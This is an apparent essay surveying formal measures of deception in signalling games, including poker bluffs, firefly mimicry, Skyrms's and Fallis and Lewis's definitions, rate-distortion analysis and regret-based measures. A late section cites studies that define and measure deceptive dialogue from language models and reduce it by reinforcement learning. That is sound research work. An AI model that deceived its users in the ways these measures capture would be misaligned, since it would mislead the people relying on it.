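Bluffs work in poker even though players know that their opponents bluff. Suppose half of all hands are strong, and a player bets on every strong hand and a third of the weak ones. Three in four bets then come from a strong hand. When the player bluffs, an opponent who knows these figures and calculates correctly will still lower their probability that the hand is weak from 1/2 to 1/4.

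The misinterpretation gap here is zero, and the opponent gains the full mutual information, an average of 0.459 bits per hand. If deception requires a misreading, the opponent is not deceived. Sobel quotes the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis", in which players know one another's strategies. But the bluffs, which make up one hand in six, count as deceptive if deception is judged by accuracy, because the opponent loses one bit on each of them.

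The two sides are partly judging different things. Martínez judges the whole policy. The 2021 essay *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* explains that he treats sender and receiver as colluding to form a channel between states and acts, which draws attention away from individual signals. Judging the whole policy is right for an opponent deciding whether to pay attention to bets at all, but a complaint of deceit is usually about one message on one occasion.

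### Fireflies that expect mimics

The standard example is a firefly that imitates another species' mating signal, and *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, by Zack Davis, assigns probabilities to it. A firefly explores a new patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates give the mating flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain of a mate. Then a predator evolves that gives the same flash and eats whoever approaches. The prey still trust the flash, so when it comes from a predator, their probability for "predator" drops from 1/6 to zero. Both the misinterpretation gap and the loss in logarithmic score are infinite.

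Once the prey have adapted, if mates and predators always flash, a flash moves the prey's beliefs to 2/3 for "mate" and 1/3 for "predator". It rules out an empty patch but leaves the odds of mate to predator unchanged at two to one. When a predator is there, the flash doubles the probability the prey assign to the truth, a gain of 1 bit. The Brier and spherical scores improve too.

This is why Fallis and Lewis do not count the adapted case as deception, although they admit it seems like deception. If the flash were misleading despite making beliefs more accurate, a shell-game player who turns over an empty cup would also be misled.

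Their conclusion also depends on the list of states. If the prey distinguish only "mate" from "no mate", a predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3, and the signal misleads by any reasonable score. The longer list seems better suited to a firefly, because an empty patch and a predator have very different consequences for it. But the shorter list captures the increase in the probability of a mate. A reader commenting on Davis's essay argues that this increase is what attracts the prey, which explains why the predator uses this flash rather than another signal.

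Davis is dissatisfied with Fallis and Lewis's answer. He compares it to an executive's question in the book *Moral Mazes* about whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows people are lying. Davis cares less about the definition of "deceptive" than about what the predator's behaviour is adapted to do, which is to make the prey's beliefs inaccurate. He also wants to explain why it seems natural to call the flash a mating signal, when "two-thirds mating, one-third luring" would describe its information better.

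### What the flash means

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, answer this question by separating a signal's information from its content. The information depends on everyone who sends the signal, including mimics, while the content depends only on situations in which sender and receiver have the same interests.

They imagine chance choosing first the context and then the state. If we keep only the contexts of common interest, here meetings between fireflies of the same species, we get one of Lewis's signalling games. At its equilibrium, the flash means roughly "I am a female of your species, ready to mate". A predator that gives the flash therefore sends a false signal, however well the prey have adapted. Similarly, the name "Louis Vuitton" does not get its meaning from vendors of fake handbags, even if they account for most of its use.

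Davis adopts this answer and compares deception to a hole, which cannot exist without some material around it. The comparison suits falsehood better than deception. Skyrms and Barrett explain how the adapted flash can be false, but seeing it does not make the prey's beliefs less accurate. A false signal that the receiver correctly discounts is closer to what Sobel calls a lie.

Other theories of content mostly agree about the fireflies. Shea and colleagues list the states in which each player benefits from the response to a signal. By Skyrms and Barrett's calculation, the sender benefits whether it is a mate or a predator, but the receiver benefits only if the sender is a mate, so the flash means "mate". Birch considers the equilibria in which every state has its own signal and uses the one closest to actual behaviour. This can give odd results when even that equilibrium is far from actual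 behaviour. For example, a signal that the sender uses only in the third state might come out as meaning "the second state". Skyrms and Barrett avoid this problem, but they accept that their proposal does not determine the meaning of a signal that is never used where interests coincide.

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later changed their position on mimicry and offered their own account of content, on which the mimic misleads and deceives the receiver. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) does not rely on equilibrium. It defines a trait as deceptive if its function is to produce, by partly copying something, the mental or perceptual state that the original would produce, but with false content. The predator's flash counts as deceptive however many flashes come from predators. So does the shape of a stick insect, although it is not a signal.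 The definition contains no probabilities, so it can classify a trait as deceptive but cannot measure how deceptive it is.

Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how lying could develop once a signal has a meaning. Their model is based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false predator alarms to scare others away from food. The simulated sender and receiver first learn an honest alarm by drawing balls from urns. A second module in the sender then learns when to override it. A predator is present half the time, and the sender could profit from a lie half the time.

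The sender typically learnt to lie when there was an opportunity and no predator, which was a quarter of the time, and the alarm kept its meaning. When opportunities to lie were much more common, the lies eventually made the alarm meaningless. In the first case, two in three alarms are true even if the sender lies at every safe opportunity, so a receiver who knows this should keep fleeing. But each false alarm still lowers that receiver's probability for "no predator" from 1/2 to 1/3, so the receiver ends up further from the truth, unlike the adapted firefly.

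### Misled by a known policy

Bayes' rule explains the difference. For a receiver who knows the policy,

P(s|m) / P(s) = σ(m|s) / σ(m),

where σ(m) is how often the sender sends m overall. A message lowers the probability of the true state exactly when the sender uses it less often in that state than on average. A predator firefly always flashes, so its flash cannot do this. The monkey calls only half of the time when there is no predator, but three quarters of the time overall. On the logarithmic score, then, a sender can mislead a receiver who knows the policy only by varying its message within a state.

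Fallis and Lewis construct an equilibrium in which this happens, using payoffs from Skyrms. They imagine a species with three equally common types of female. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. Each cell gives her payoff, then his:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

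In Signaling System 1.2, terrestrial females send message 1 with probability 7/9 and message 2 with probability 2/9. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send message 3. After message 1, a male who knows this policy assigns probability 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. His average payoff would be 7.8 on dry land and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. He also chooses the beach after message 2, and he chooses the water after message 3. Neither side has a reason to change, because every female gets 10, the most she can, and the male cannot do better given what he knows.

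When an amphibious female sends message 1, the male's probability for the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He has also correctly ruled out "aquatic", so his beliefs are not obviously worse overall. Fallis and Lewis settle this without choosing a score, by comparing his beliefs before and after the message with a third distribution, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This distribution is more accurate than his later belief, (7/9, 2/9, 0), because it gives more probability to the truth and no more to any falsehood. It is no more accurate than his original belief, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the same probability to the truth and spreads the rest more evenly. The message has therefore made his beliefs less accurate. The logarithmic penalty, for example, rises from 1.585 to 2.170 bits.

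He still gains an average of 1.08 bits per encounter, and only about 15% of messages mislead him. No female misuses a signal in McWhirter's sense either, because they can all follow the same policy, in which case none departs from common usage. If this is deception, then deception requires neither a misinterpretation gap nor a sender who departs from common usage.

Fallis and Lewis argue that the misleading signal is deceptive because, given how the female benefits from the policy, the signal is no accident. She averages 10, compared with 4.7 if she always revealed her type. But she would also average 10 if terrestrial and amphibious females shared one message, which would mislead nobody. The male goes to the beach either way, so the part of the message that misleads him gains her nothing. Fallis and Lewis reply that many equilibria of this game contain misleading signals, but that does not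 show that the females benefit from them.

In another of their examples, the misleading signal does benefit its sender. The females have only two messages. An amphibious female gets 2 if she shares a message with the aquatic ones and 5 if she passes as terrestrial, which doesn't change the male's best response. When she passes as terrestrial two times in seven, his beliefs after the message are again 7/9 and 2/9. But because the lie benefits her, it becomes more common. Once she tells it more than half of the time, it no longer lowers the probability of the truth, and eventually she tells it every time. As with the fireflies, the signal stops being misleading when the mimic uses it consistently.

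### Uses that would undermine the signal

Godfrey-Smith proposes a different test. Some uses of a signal help to keep senders and receivers using it, while others would undermine the signaling if they became more common, and he counts only the latter as deceptive. A male vervet monkey who gives a false alarm to keep a rival away depends on other monkeys' genuine alarms. The predatory firefly likewise depends on the flashes of real mates, so its own flash remains deceptive after the prey adapt.

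Fallis and Lewis turn this into a precise test. They increase the probability that the sender uses a message in one state, leave the rest of the policy alone, and ask whether the receiver would ever do better by responding differently. Applied to Signaling System 1.2, the test seems to get two cases wrong:

- An amphibious female's message 1 misleads the male, but it passes the test. Even if amphibious females always sent it, the beach would remain his best choice.
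- Her message 2 raises the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 7/9, but it fails the test. If she sent it more than eight times in nine, the male would do better to take her to the water.

The test may be too narrow, because it holds the number of each type fixed. The predators in Davis's example already flash every time, so their probability of flashing cannot increase and they would pass. Godfrey-Smith's intended result requires "more common" to include an increase in the number of predators. The first objection then disappears, because the male would stop going to the beach after message 1 if amphibious females became more than 14 times as common as terrestrial ones. The second objection remains, because he would change his response to message 2 much sooner. Godfrey-Smith's test therefore detects dependence on other senders' behaviour, but a sender can also fail it for being too informative.

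### Universal deception

Kant argued that if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage, lying would be self-defeating. Skyrms claimed to have a counterexample, an equilibrium in which every signal deceives. It extends the case where terrestrial and amphibious females share a message that Skyrms calls a half-truth.

Godfrey-Smith rejects that label and also replies that every use of the shared message contributes equally to maintaining the signal. Fallis and Lewis add that every signal in Skyrms's full counterexample rules out false states, so it makes the receiver's beliefs more accurate. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, Fallis accepts the claim only under Chisholm and Feehan's wider sense of deception, which includes keeping someone ignorant.

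On the accuracy view, a version of Kant's claim follows from the mathematics. A receiver who has the right prior and knows the policy cannot lose accuracy on average, by any proper score. Not every message can mislead this receiver, therefore, but most can if each does little harm. Suppose 90% of machines are faulty, and an inspector passes all the sound ones and 99% of the faulty ones. A "pass" lowers a well-informed buyer's probability for "faulty" from 90% to 89.9%. About 89% of all reports are passes for faulty machines, and each of these misleads the buyer by only a tenth of a percentage point.

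### Comparing a message with its alternatives

Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after a message with the beliefs that another available message would have produced, not with the prior. Write μₘ for the receiver's beliefs after message m. The message is deceptive in state s if there is another message n, which leaves s possible, such that

μₘ = p μₙ + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives s no probability at all. In other words, sending m instead of n has the effect of mixing something completely false into the receiver's beliefs. When an amphibious female sends message 1 instead of message 2, the male's beliefs are a mixture of 2/7 of what message 2 would have produced and 5/7 certainty that she is terrestrial. Sobel's definition therefore agrees with Fallis and Lewis about this signal.

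Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline because using it can mean blaming senders for things they do not control. Suppose a receiver reaches the same wrong conclusion whatever the sender does. Every message then leaves the receiver worse off than the prior did, so every message would count as deceptive if judged against the prior. Under Sobel's definition, none of them is deceptive, because no other message would have helped. When there are finitely many messages, a sender always has some policy that deceives nobody.

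The definition has several consequences for equilibrium:

- If each state has its own message, there is no deception, because the receiver always learns the truth.
- If the receiver ignores all messages, including unexpected ones, there is no deception either.
- In between, deception is possible. It is typical when players bluff in games like poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players randomise.

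Sobel also points out that a receiver may knowingly accept some deception. In a partly informative equilibrium, the receiver is not deceived "on average" but will sometimes make a worse choice because of what the sender said. The receiver could prevent this only by ignoring the sender altogether, which would be worse.

The main drawback of the definition is that it counts some withholding as deception. A seller who could prove exactly how good a product is, but proves only that it is not terrible, deceives the buyer by this standard even though the buyer now knows more. Whether a message is deceptive also depends on what else the sender could have done. If a predator of adapted fireflies can only give their mating flash or stay dark, the flash is not deceptive, because darkness would convince the prey that the patch was empty. If the predator could instead give its own species' flash, and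 the prey would recognise it, the mating flash becomes deceptive even though it produces the same beliefs as before.

### When a known policy reveals, hides or misleads

Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, work out when a sender would choose to mix messages in this way. In their Bayesian persuasion setting, the sender announces a policy and is committed to it. The receiver tries to guess the state and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The paper distinguishes policies that reveal every state, policies that hide information by always sending the same message in several states, and randomised policies, which it calls "misinformation", in which a state gets more than one message and shares at least one of them with another state.

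If sender and receiver have identical payoffs, the sender does best by revealing everything, and if their payoffs are exactly opposed, by revealing nothing. With two states that are not equally likely, the results are:

| What the sender wants | Best policy |
|---|---|
| A correct guess in both states | Reveal the state |
| A wrong guess in the less likely state, at least as strongly as in the likelier one | Reveal nothing |
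| A wrong guess in the likelier state, and either a correct guess or, less strongly, a wrong guess in the other | Randomise |

Lin and Liu's car dealer is an example of the last row. The dealer wants buyers to think every car is good, and so wants them to guess wrong only about bad cars, which are more likely than good ones. The best policy is the test the dealer promised, under which half of the cars that pass are good. Buyers are then indifferent, and in the model they break ties in the dealer's favour by assumption.

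Each time a bad car passes, a buyer who knows all this lowers the probability that it is bad from 70% to 50%. This is a better example of deception under a known policy than the amphibious females, because the sale depends on the misleading message. The buyer gains 0.281 bits per car on average, but still guesses correctly only 70% of the time, which is no better than assuming that every car is bad. The example depends on the dealer's commitment, because checking the pass rate would not be enough to enforce the promise.

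The randomised policy works by making the receiver undecided between guesses. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that, with any number of states, the sender needs to consider only beliefs that are split equally among one or more of the states. For three states there are seven such beliefs, including the three certainties. They also prove that if the sender's expected payoff changes continuously with the receiver's beliefs, the sender should reveal either everything or nothing. Continuity means that whenever the receiver is undecided between two guesses, the sender does not care which one the receiver makes, and so gains nothing by making the receiver undecided.

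Kazıklı and colleagues' distinction between hiding and misinformation nearly matches the accuracy view. A deterministic policy can only rule states out, so it never lowers the probability that a receiver who knows the policy assigns to the truth. But some randomised policies do not lower it either. Under their distinction, the policy of the witnesses who gave the searcher directions would count as misinformation, although even a hinderer's lie raised the probability of the true direction.

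## Whether payoffs belong in the measure

A measure in bits does not depend on what the receiver stands to lose or the sender to gain. After the lenient inspector's "pass", the trusting buyer's belief error is 0.550 bits whether the machine is a parachute release or a doorbell, and whether the inspector took a bribe or was only tired. Someone deciding how severely to punish the inspector would want to distinguish those cases. But leaving payoffs out lets an investigator calculate the measure without first settling what anybody wants. Also, a false story about a doorbell still seems to deceive a buyer who believes it, even if the buyer loses nothing.

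A measure of deception can use payoffs as a condition, counting a misleading message as deceptive only if someone gains or loses by it. It can also use payoffs instead of bits, measuring a deception by the size of the loss it causes.

### Telling deception from accident

A careful inspector sometimes passes a faulty machine by mistake, which misleads the buyer but is not deception. With people, we can explain the difference by intention. Skyrms wants a definition that also covers bacteria and fireflies, so he requires instead that the sender benefit. As Fallis and Lewis explain, if a misleading signal benefits its sender, natural selection or learning will reinforce it, so its continued use is not an accident.

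They accept this reasoning but not the way Skyrms measures the benefit. He compares the sender's payoff with what she would have received if the receiver had known the true state. To show that a sender can pass this test by accident, Fallis and Lewis construct a game they call Game 2, with two equally common types of female. Each cell gives her payoff, then the male's:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
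|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females send message 1 with probability 3/4 and message 3 with probability 1/4. Amphibious females send messages 1 and 2 with probability 3/8 each, and message 3 with probability 1/4. A male who knows this does best by choosing dry land after message 1, the water after message 2 and the beach after message 3.

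When an amphibious female sends message 1, the male's probability for the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4, whereas she would have got nothing if he had known her type and taken her to the water. He gets nothing instead of 10. All of Skyrms's conditions hold. But message 3 would have earned her 12, and it misleads nobody, because both types send it equally often. In the model of evolution that Skyrms uses, a message becomes rarer in a state if it earns less than the average there. The average for amphibious females is 4.5, so message 1 would become rarer among them.

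The result is less clear for the female's policy as a whole. Its average payoff is 8.25, compared with 6 for always revealing her type and 12 for always sending the same message. Females would therefore have a reason to adopt it if they had been revealing their type, but not if they had been sending the same message every time. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the misleading message might be deception, depending on what females did before, but that Skyrms's test does not guarantee that it is.

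Skyrms's test can also be too strict. In their game with only two messages, the lie that spreads gives an amphibious female a payoff of 5, but she would get 10 if the male knew her type, so by this test she does not benefit. Comparing her payoff with what she would get from the other messages she could actually send gives the right answer in both games. This comparison still would not settle every case, because a message can benefit its sender on one occasion even if the policy that includes it does not.

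Artiga and Paternotte would drop the benefit condition. In *Deception: a functional account*, they count a trait as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformative states, meaning it persists because it caused them in the past. This definition also excludes mere errors, and it allows any combination of gains and losses for sender and receiver.

### Harm to the receiver

Skyrms's definition requires that the sender benefit "at the expense of the receiver", although he did not think much depended on this clause. He suggested calling deception "strong" if it harms the receiver and "weak" if it does not. Fallis and Lewis give two reasons for leaving the clause out. First, people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment or upsetting news. Second, harm to the receiver does not explain why the sender sends the signal, so it does not help distinguish deception from accident.

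The second reason seems decisive if that separation is the only purpose of the condition. But a regulator also uses the condition to decide what is worth prosecuting. *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on consumers. One of its examples is an advertisement claiming that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The commission considered this misleading, though not literally false, because half of the children in the underlying study showed no improvement.

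Sobel separates the deception in such a case (the inaccurate impression of the cereal's benefits) from the *damage* (people buy too much of it). His earlier paper on lying and deception makes the same distinction, which allows an investigator to measure and report the two separately.

### Sender and receiver as partners

Martínez objects to judging individual signals by who gains from them. In *Deception as Cooperation*, he takes the three-female game that Skyrms used and treats it as a problem in *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that asks how much information a channel must carry to keep errors below a given level. A *distortion* measures how bad an error is. Martínez obtains one from each player's payoffs:

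distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

It is 0 for the best result and 1 for the worst. The table repeats the payoffs, female first, with the corresponding distortions in brackets:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 (0.8, 0) | 0, 0 (1, 1) | 10, 8 (0, 0.2) |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 (1, 1) | 2, 10 (0.8, 0) | 10, 8 (0, 0.2) |
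| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 (1, 1) | 10, 10 (0, 0) | 0, 0 (1, 1) |

Together, the sender's and receiver's policies determine how likely each act is in each state. Martínez calls this combination the channel, and its rate is I(S;A), the mutual information between states and acts. For any pair of distortion targets, he asks for the lowest rate at which some channel meets both:

R(D₁, D₂) = min I(S;A),

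where the minimum is over channels whose average distortion is at most D₁ for the sender and D₂ for the receiver. This depends only on the states' probabilities and the payoffs, so it describes the problem the players face before they have settled on any policies. In Lewis's game with three equally likely states, for example, the players need 1.58 bits to avoid all errors. With no communication, the best they can do is an average distortion of 2/3.

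In Skyrms's game, no channel gives both players a distortion of zero. The best channels lie on a *Pareto frontier*, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. This frontier is a straight line between two equilibria, and Martínez calls its midpoint "Center".

| Channel | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Average payoffs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for sender | 0 | 0.133 | 10, 8.67 | 0.918 bits |
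| Center | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.33, 9.33 | 0.737 bits |
| Best for receiver | 0.533 | 0 | 4.67, 10 | 0.918 bits |

The rate is the same at the end of the line where the female gets everything she wants and at the end where the male gets everything he wants, so mutual information alone would not show who benefits.

At Center, each player gives up half of the difference between the two ends. Their distortions are not equal there, but they are at another point on the line, where both are 0.107. At Center, the male takes terrestrial females to the beach 70% of the time and to dry land 30%. He takes amphibious females to the beach 30% of the time and to the water 70%, and purely aquatic females always to the water.

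The players can achieve this if the female chooses among three messages with those probabilities and the male responds to each with a fixed act. When an amphibious female sends the "beach" message, the male's probability for the truth falls from 1/3 to 0.3. His logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores all get worse, and she earns 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type. Skyrms would therefore have grounds to call the message deceptive, and so would Fallis and Lewis. Martínez finds it awkward to say that she is manipulating him when the arrangement is a fair compromise. He adds that if the sender is manipulating the receiver at the sender's best equilibrium, then the receiver is also manipulating the sender at the other equilibrium, by refusing to go to the beach.

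The argument about manipulation is persuasive, but it does not show that the message isn't deceptive. The same channel can arise without any misleading messages. Suppose every female reveals her type, and the male then chooses at random, taking 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones to the beach. The payoffs and the rate are unchanged, but no message lowers the probability of the truth. I(S;A) depends on both the sender's behaviour and the receiver's, so it doesn't show whether the female misled the male or he knowingly made a concession.

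Neither version is stable either. If the males respond to each message with a fixed act, terrestrial and amphibious females do better by always sending the "beach" message. If the females reveal everything, the males do better by never going to the beach. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium reaches Center, so a fair compromise would need outside enforcement.

In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, Davis accepts more of the argument. He imagines a public health agency that advises people not to buy face masks during a pandemic, to prevent panic-buying that would leave doctors without any. This looks dishonest if we expect the agency to describe how to avoid disease. If we regard its statements only as signals that lead to acts, the agency is choosing the signals with the best results. Davis is willing to accept that it may not be straightforward to call such a signal a lie. But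 he still wants to distinguish messages designed to reflect what matters for people's decisions from messages designed to control those decisions.

In reply to the essay, one reader points out that the agency loses credibility, and with it the power to influence people next time. The strongest reply is that most senders use a shared code in a way that helps anyone who takes the messages at face value, while a few use it to manipulate people and succeed because listeners cannot easily tell them apart. Listeners then have to accept being misled, trust everyone less, or spend resources identifying the manipulators.

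The inspectors illustrate the middle option. If one inspector in ten is the reversed kind and the rest are careful, a buyer who knows this but cannot tell them apart gets 0.320 bits from each report instead of 0.531. The buyer adjusts correctly and does not misread the reports on average, but the honest inspectors' reports lose two fifths of their informational value. A two-player game leaves out this loss to honest senders, so it can make deception look more cooperative than it is.

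### Measuring deception by regret

If what matters is how a message affects someone's choices, we could measure deception by the resulting loss. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose this for communication between people and machines. They define the listener's *regret* in state s as

regret(s) = Σ E[r(s, a⁰)] − Σ E[r(s, a)],

where r is the listener's reward, a is what the listener does after hearing the speaker, a⁰ is what the listener would have done on prior beliefs alone, and the sums run over the steps of the interaction. Positive regret means that the listener would have done better without the speaker, and the speaker then counts as deceptive. Negative regret makes the speaker "altruistic", and zero makes the speaker neutral. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because the text calls positive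 regret deceptive.)

In their example, a seller, Sam, tells a buyer, Luca, about some features of a house, and Luca must decide whether to sign up for a showing. Suppose a showing is worth 2 to Luca if the house has a third bedroom and −1, for the wasted time, if it does not. Luca thinks there is a 25% chance of a third bedroom, so without Sam he would not sign up. If Sam falsely says there is one and Luca signs up, the regret is 1. If Luca had started at 50%, he would have signed up anyway, and the same lie would produce no regret.

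The definition is flexible because the reward can be the result of a task, such as viewing the right house, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If the reward is the logarithmic score, the trusting buyer's average regret with the lenient inspector is 0.420 bits, the amount of accuracy the buyer loses because of the reports. If the reward is the payoff to a buyer who gains 1 from a sound machine and loses 4 on a faulty one, the average regret is the average loss of 0.95.

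Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of ten exchanges in each of three scenarios, from 1 to 5. The table shows how closely three versions of regret correlated with the ratings:

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Chat between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

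They conclude that both beliefs and task rewards contribute to people's idea of deception. That is probably right, but the evidence for beliefs is stronger. Belief regret did better than task regret in every scenario, and adding the task reward made almost no difference in the house sale. They also chose the combination by regression on human ratings, which gives it an advantage over either part alone.

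A follow-up study, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, uses the name "deceptive regret" for a different quantity, the total change in the listener's probabilities in any direction, which measures belief movement and includes no payoffs. Across 60 dialogues, this quantity correlated with human ratings at 0.738, and the change in the listener's distance from the truth correlated with them at 0.788. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks and raters were different, but a measure evidently can match people's judgments fairly well without including payoffs.

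Regret can also count honest mistakes as deception. The careful inspector passes a tenth of faulty machines, and the trusting buyer loses 4 on each of these. The buyer's expected regret when a machine is faulty is therefore 0.4, so the careful inspector counts as deceptive about faulty machines, despite being helpful on average. The measure would need a further condition, such as sender benefit, to exclude this case.

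The result also depends on the baseline. In the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues instead compare the victim with a player who could see through the deception. Suppose a buyer mistakes the careful inspector for the lenient one and never buys. This buyer has no regret relative to acting on the prior, but a regret of 0.25 per machine relative to a buyer who knows the inspector's policy, all of it caused by the buyer's own suspicion.

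### The decisions behind a measure of accuracy

Measures of accuracy are also partly tied to payoffs. Sobel proves that several definitions of being further from the truth correspond to particular families of receivers. One belief is worse than another for a family if no receiver in it does better with that belief and at least one does worse. Each receiver chooses the act that is best according to the belief and gets that act's payoff in the true state.

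| What makes a belief worse | Receivers who do worse |
|---|---|
| The truth is less probable | Those with logarithmic payoffs |
| The truth is less probable relative to the false states | Those with one right act for each state |
| Accepting an offer looks better when it is bad, or worse when it is good | Those who can only accept or reject |
| The belief lies further from certainty of the truth on the same straight line | All receivers |

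The logarithmic score is therefore the right measure for someone who bets in proportion to their beliefs, but not for everyone. Sobel concludes that the proper definition of deception depends on what we know about the receiver's decision. Someone deciding whether to buy a product needs a different definition from someone choosing among products or deciding how much to buy.

With two states, the four rows of the table agree, because every belief lies on one line between the two certainties. A "pass" for a faulty machine can never lead a buyer who acts on their own beliefs to a better choice, whatever the machine is for, so payoffs affect only the size of the loss. With more states, the rows can disagree, which is why the witness's lie about the missing object could raise the probability of the truth and still send the searcher the wrong way.

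The condition in the last row is very strict, because the two beliefs must divide the remaining probability among the false states in the same proportions. For example, if Tom is guilty, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is worse for every receiver than (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). It is not worse for every receiver than (1/2, 1/2, 0), because under (1/2, 1/2, 0) some detectives would arrest the second suspect. An investigator who knows nothing about the receiver's decision can use this condition safely, but it will leave many pairs of beliefs unranked.

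### Weighting the bits

Abdulhai and colleagues leave open what to say when someone's beliefs become slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the decision. One response is to keep KL divergence and weight each state by its importance to the receiver. Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024), in *Attention to Entropic Communication*, examine this *weighted relative entropy*,

Σ w(s) p(s) log₂ (p(s)/q(s)),

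where p is the better-informed belief, q is the receiver's belief, and w(s) is the weight of state s. The idea is attractive, because a sender with limited time should not spend it on details that make no difference to what the receiver does. But Enßlin and colleagues show that the formula is not proper, so the receiver can get a better value by holding the wrong belief.

Suppose errors about faulty machines matter four times as much as errors about sound ones, so the weights are 4 and 1. An inspector passes everything, so the warranted belief after a "pass" is 50%. A buyer who holds this belief has a weighted relative entropy of zero. A buyer who wrongly thinks that the machine has an 80% chance of being faulty has

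0.5 × 1 × log₂(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × 4 × log₂(0.5/0.8) = −0.695 bits,

which is lower than zero and so apparently better than knowing the right probability. If this were a measure of deception, a sender could reduce it by frightening the buyer.

Enßlin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sender, Alice, whose beliefs about a number have two peaks, at −1 and +1. Her messages can give the receiver, Bob, only a single bell-shaped belief, and larger numbers matter more to him. As she gives more weight to large numbers, minimising the weighted entropy moves Bob's belief past the peak at +1 to values she considers very unlikely.

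Their remedy is to multiply each probability in the two beliefs by its weight, rescale each belief so that it adds up to one, and take the ordinary KL divergence between the results. If every weight is positive, this divergence is zero only when the original beliefs are the same, so the measure doesn't reward exaggeration. It also treats the dangerous mistake as worse. With weights of 4 for faulty and 1 for sound, and a warranted belief of 50%, a buyer who is 90% sure that the machine is sound has an error of 0.745 bits, while one who is 90% sure that it is faulty has an error of 0.352 bits. Ordinary belief error is 0.737 bits for both.

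Enßlin and colleagues argue that a helpful sender who lacks more detailed knowledge should base the weights on how sharply the receiver's payoff falls when an act differs from the best one. If nothing the receiver does makes a difference in some state, that state gets a weight of zero, and the guarantee no longer holds because the receiver can be wrong about that state without affecting the measure.

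### Whose interests count

If the measure includes payoffs, the size of a deception depends on whose payoffs we use. A buyer who wants a working machine may lose a great deal by believing a "pass" report on a faulty one, while a buyer who wants the same machine for spare parts could believe the report and lose nothing.

People also disagree about what is good for someone. Enßlin and colleagues mention a parent and a young child with different views on how much sugar the child should eat. Suppose the parent exaggerates what sugar does to teeth and the child gives up sweets. Regret is positive if we count the child's present wishes and may be negative if we count the child's health at forty, but the child's belief about sugar is equally inaccurate either way.

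Definitions of deception that depend on payoffs can exclude deceiving someone for their own good. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that several biological definitions do so by requiring harm to the receiver. Requiring a benefit to the sender can exclude it too, because biologists call an act altruistic only if it reduces the actor's own fitness. Fallis and Lewis avoid this by also counting benefits to the sender's genes, so an animal can benefit by helping its relatives.

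Birch gives a possible example of altruistic deception in pied babblers, birds whose fledglings associate a "purr" call with food. After an alarm, adults sometimes use the call when they have no food, to lead the fledglings away from a predator. On his definition, this is deceptive because the fledglings respond in a way that would benefit them in a different situation, and they do so only because the call makes that situation seem more likely. Whether it is truly altruistic depends on what the adults lose by calling.

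Regret is negative when measured by the fledglings' survival, so the adults count as merely helpful. The call is still misleading when judged by accuracy. If it raises the fledglings' probability of food from 50% to 90% when there is none, their logarithmic score falls by 2.32 bits, whether or not they escape.

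## Estimating the measures from the behaviour of people and machines

Alon and colleagues could calculate mutual information, belief movement and the misinterpretation gap for their simulated buyer and seller because they had programmed both policies. For a real inspector and a real buyer, an investigator has to estimate these measures, and net accuracy, from records of what happened.

| Measure | What the investigator has to record |
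|---|---|
| Mutual information | The true state and the message, in many cases |
| Belief movement | The receiver's probabilities before and after each message |
| Misinterpretation gap | The true state and the message, in many cases, and how often the receiver expected each message in each state |
| Net accuracy | The true state, and the receiver's probabilities before and after each message |

Net accuracy is often the easiest measure to estimate from a conversation, because it requires neither policy. However, without the actual policy, nobody can tell how much of a loss in accuracy came from misreading the messages.

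### Too few observations

Suppose an auditor opens ten sound and ten faulty machines from an inspector who decides each report by tossing a coin. The inspector passed six of the sound machines and four of the faulty ones. The *plug-in* method, which puts these frequencies straight into the formula, gives a mutual information of 0.029 bits, although the true value is zero. Because the estimate can never fall below zero, its errors here are all upward and do not cancel out. In samples like this one it averages about 0.04 bits, nearly as much as the lenient inspector's true 0.047.

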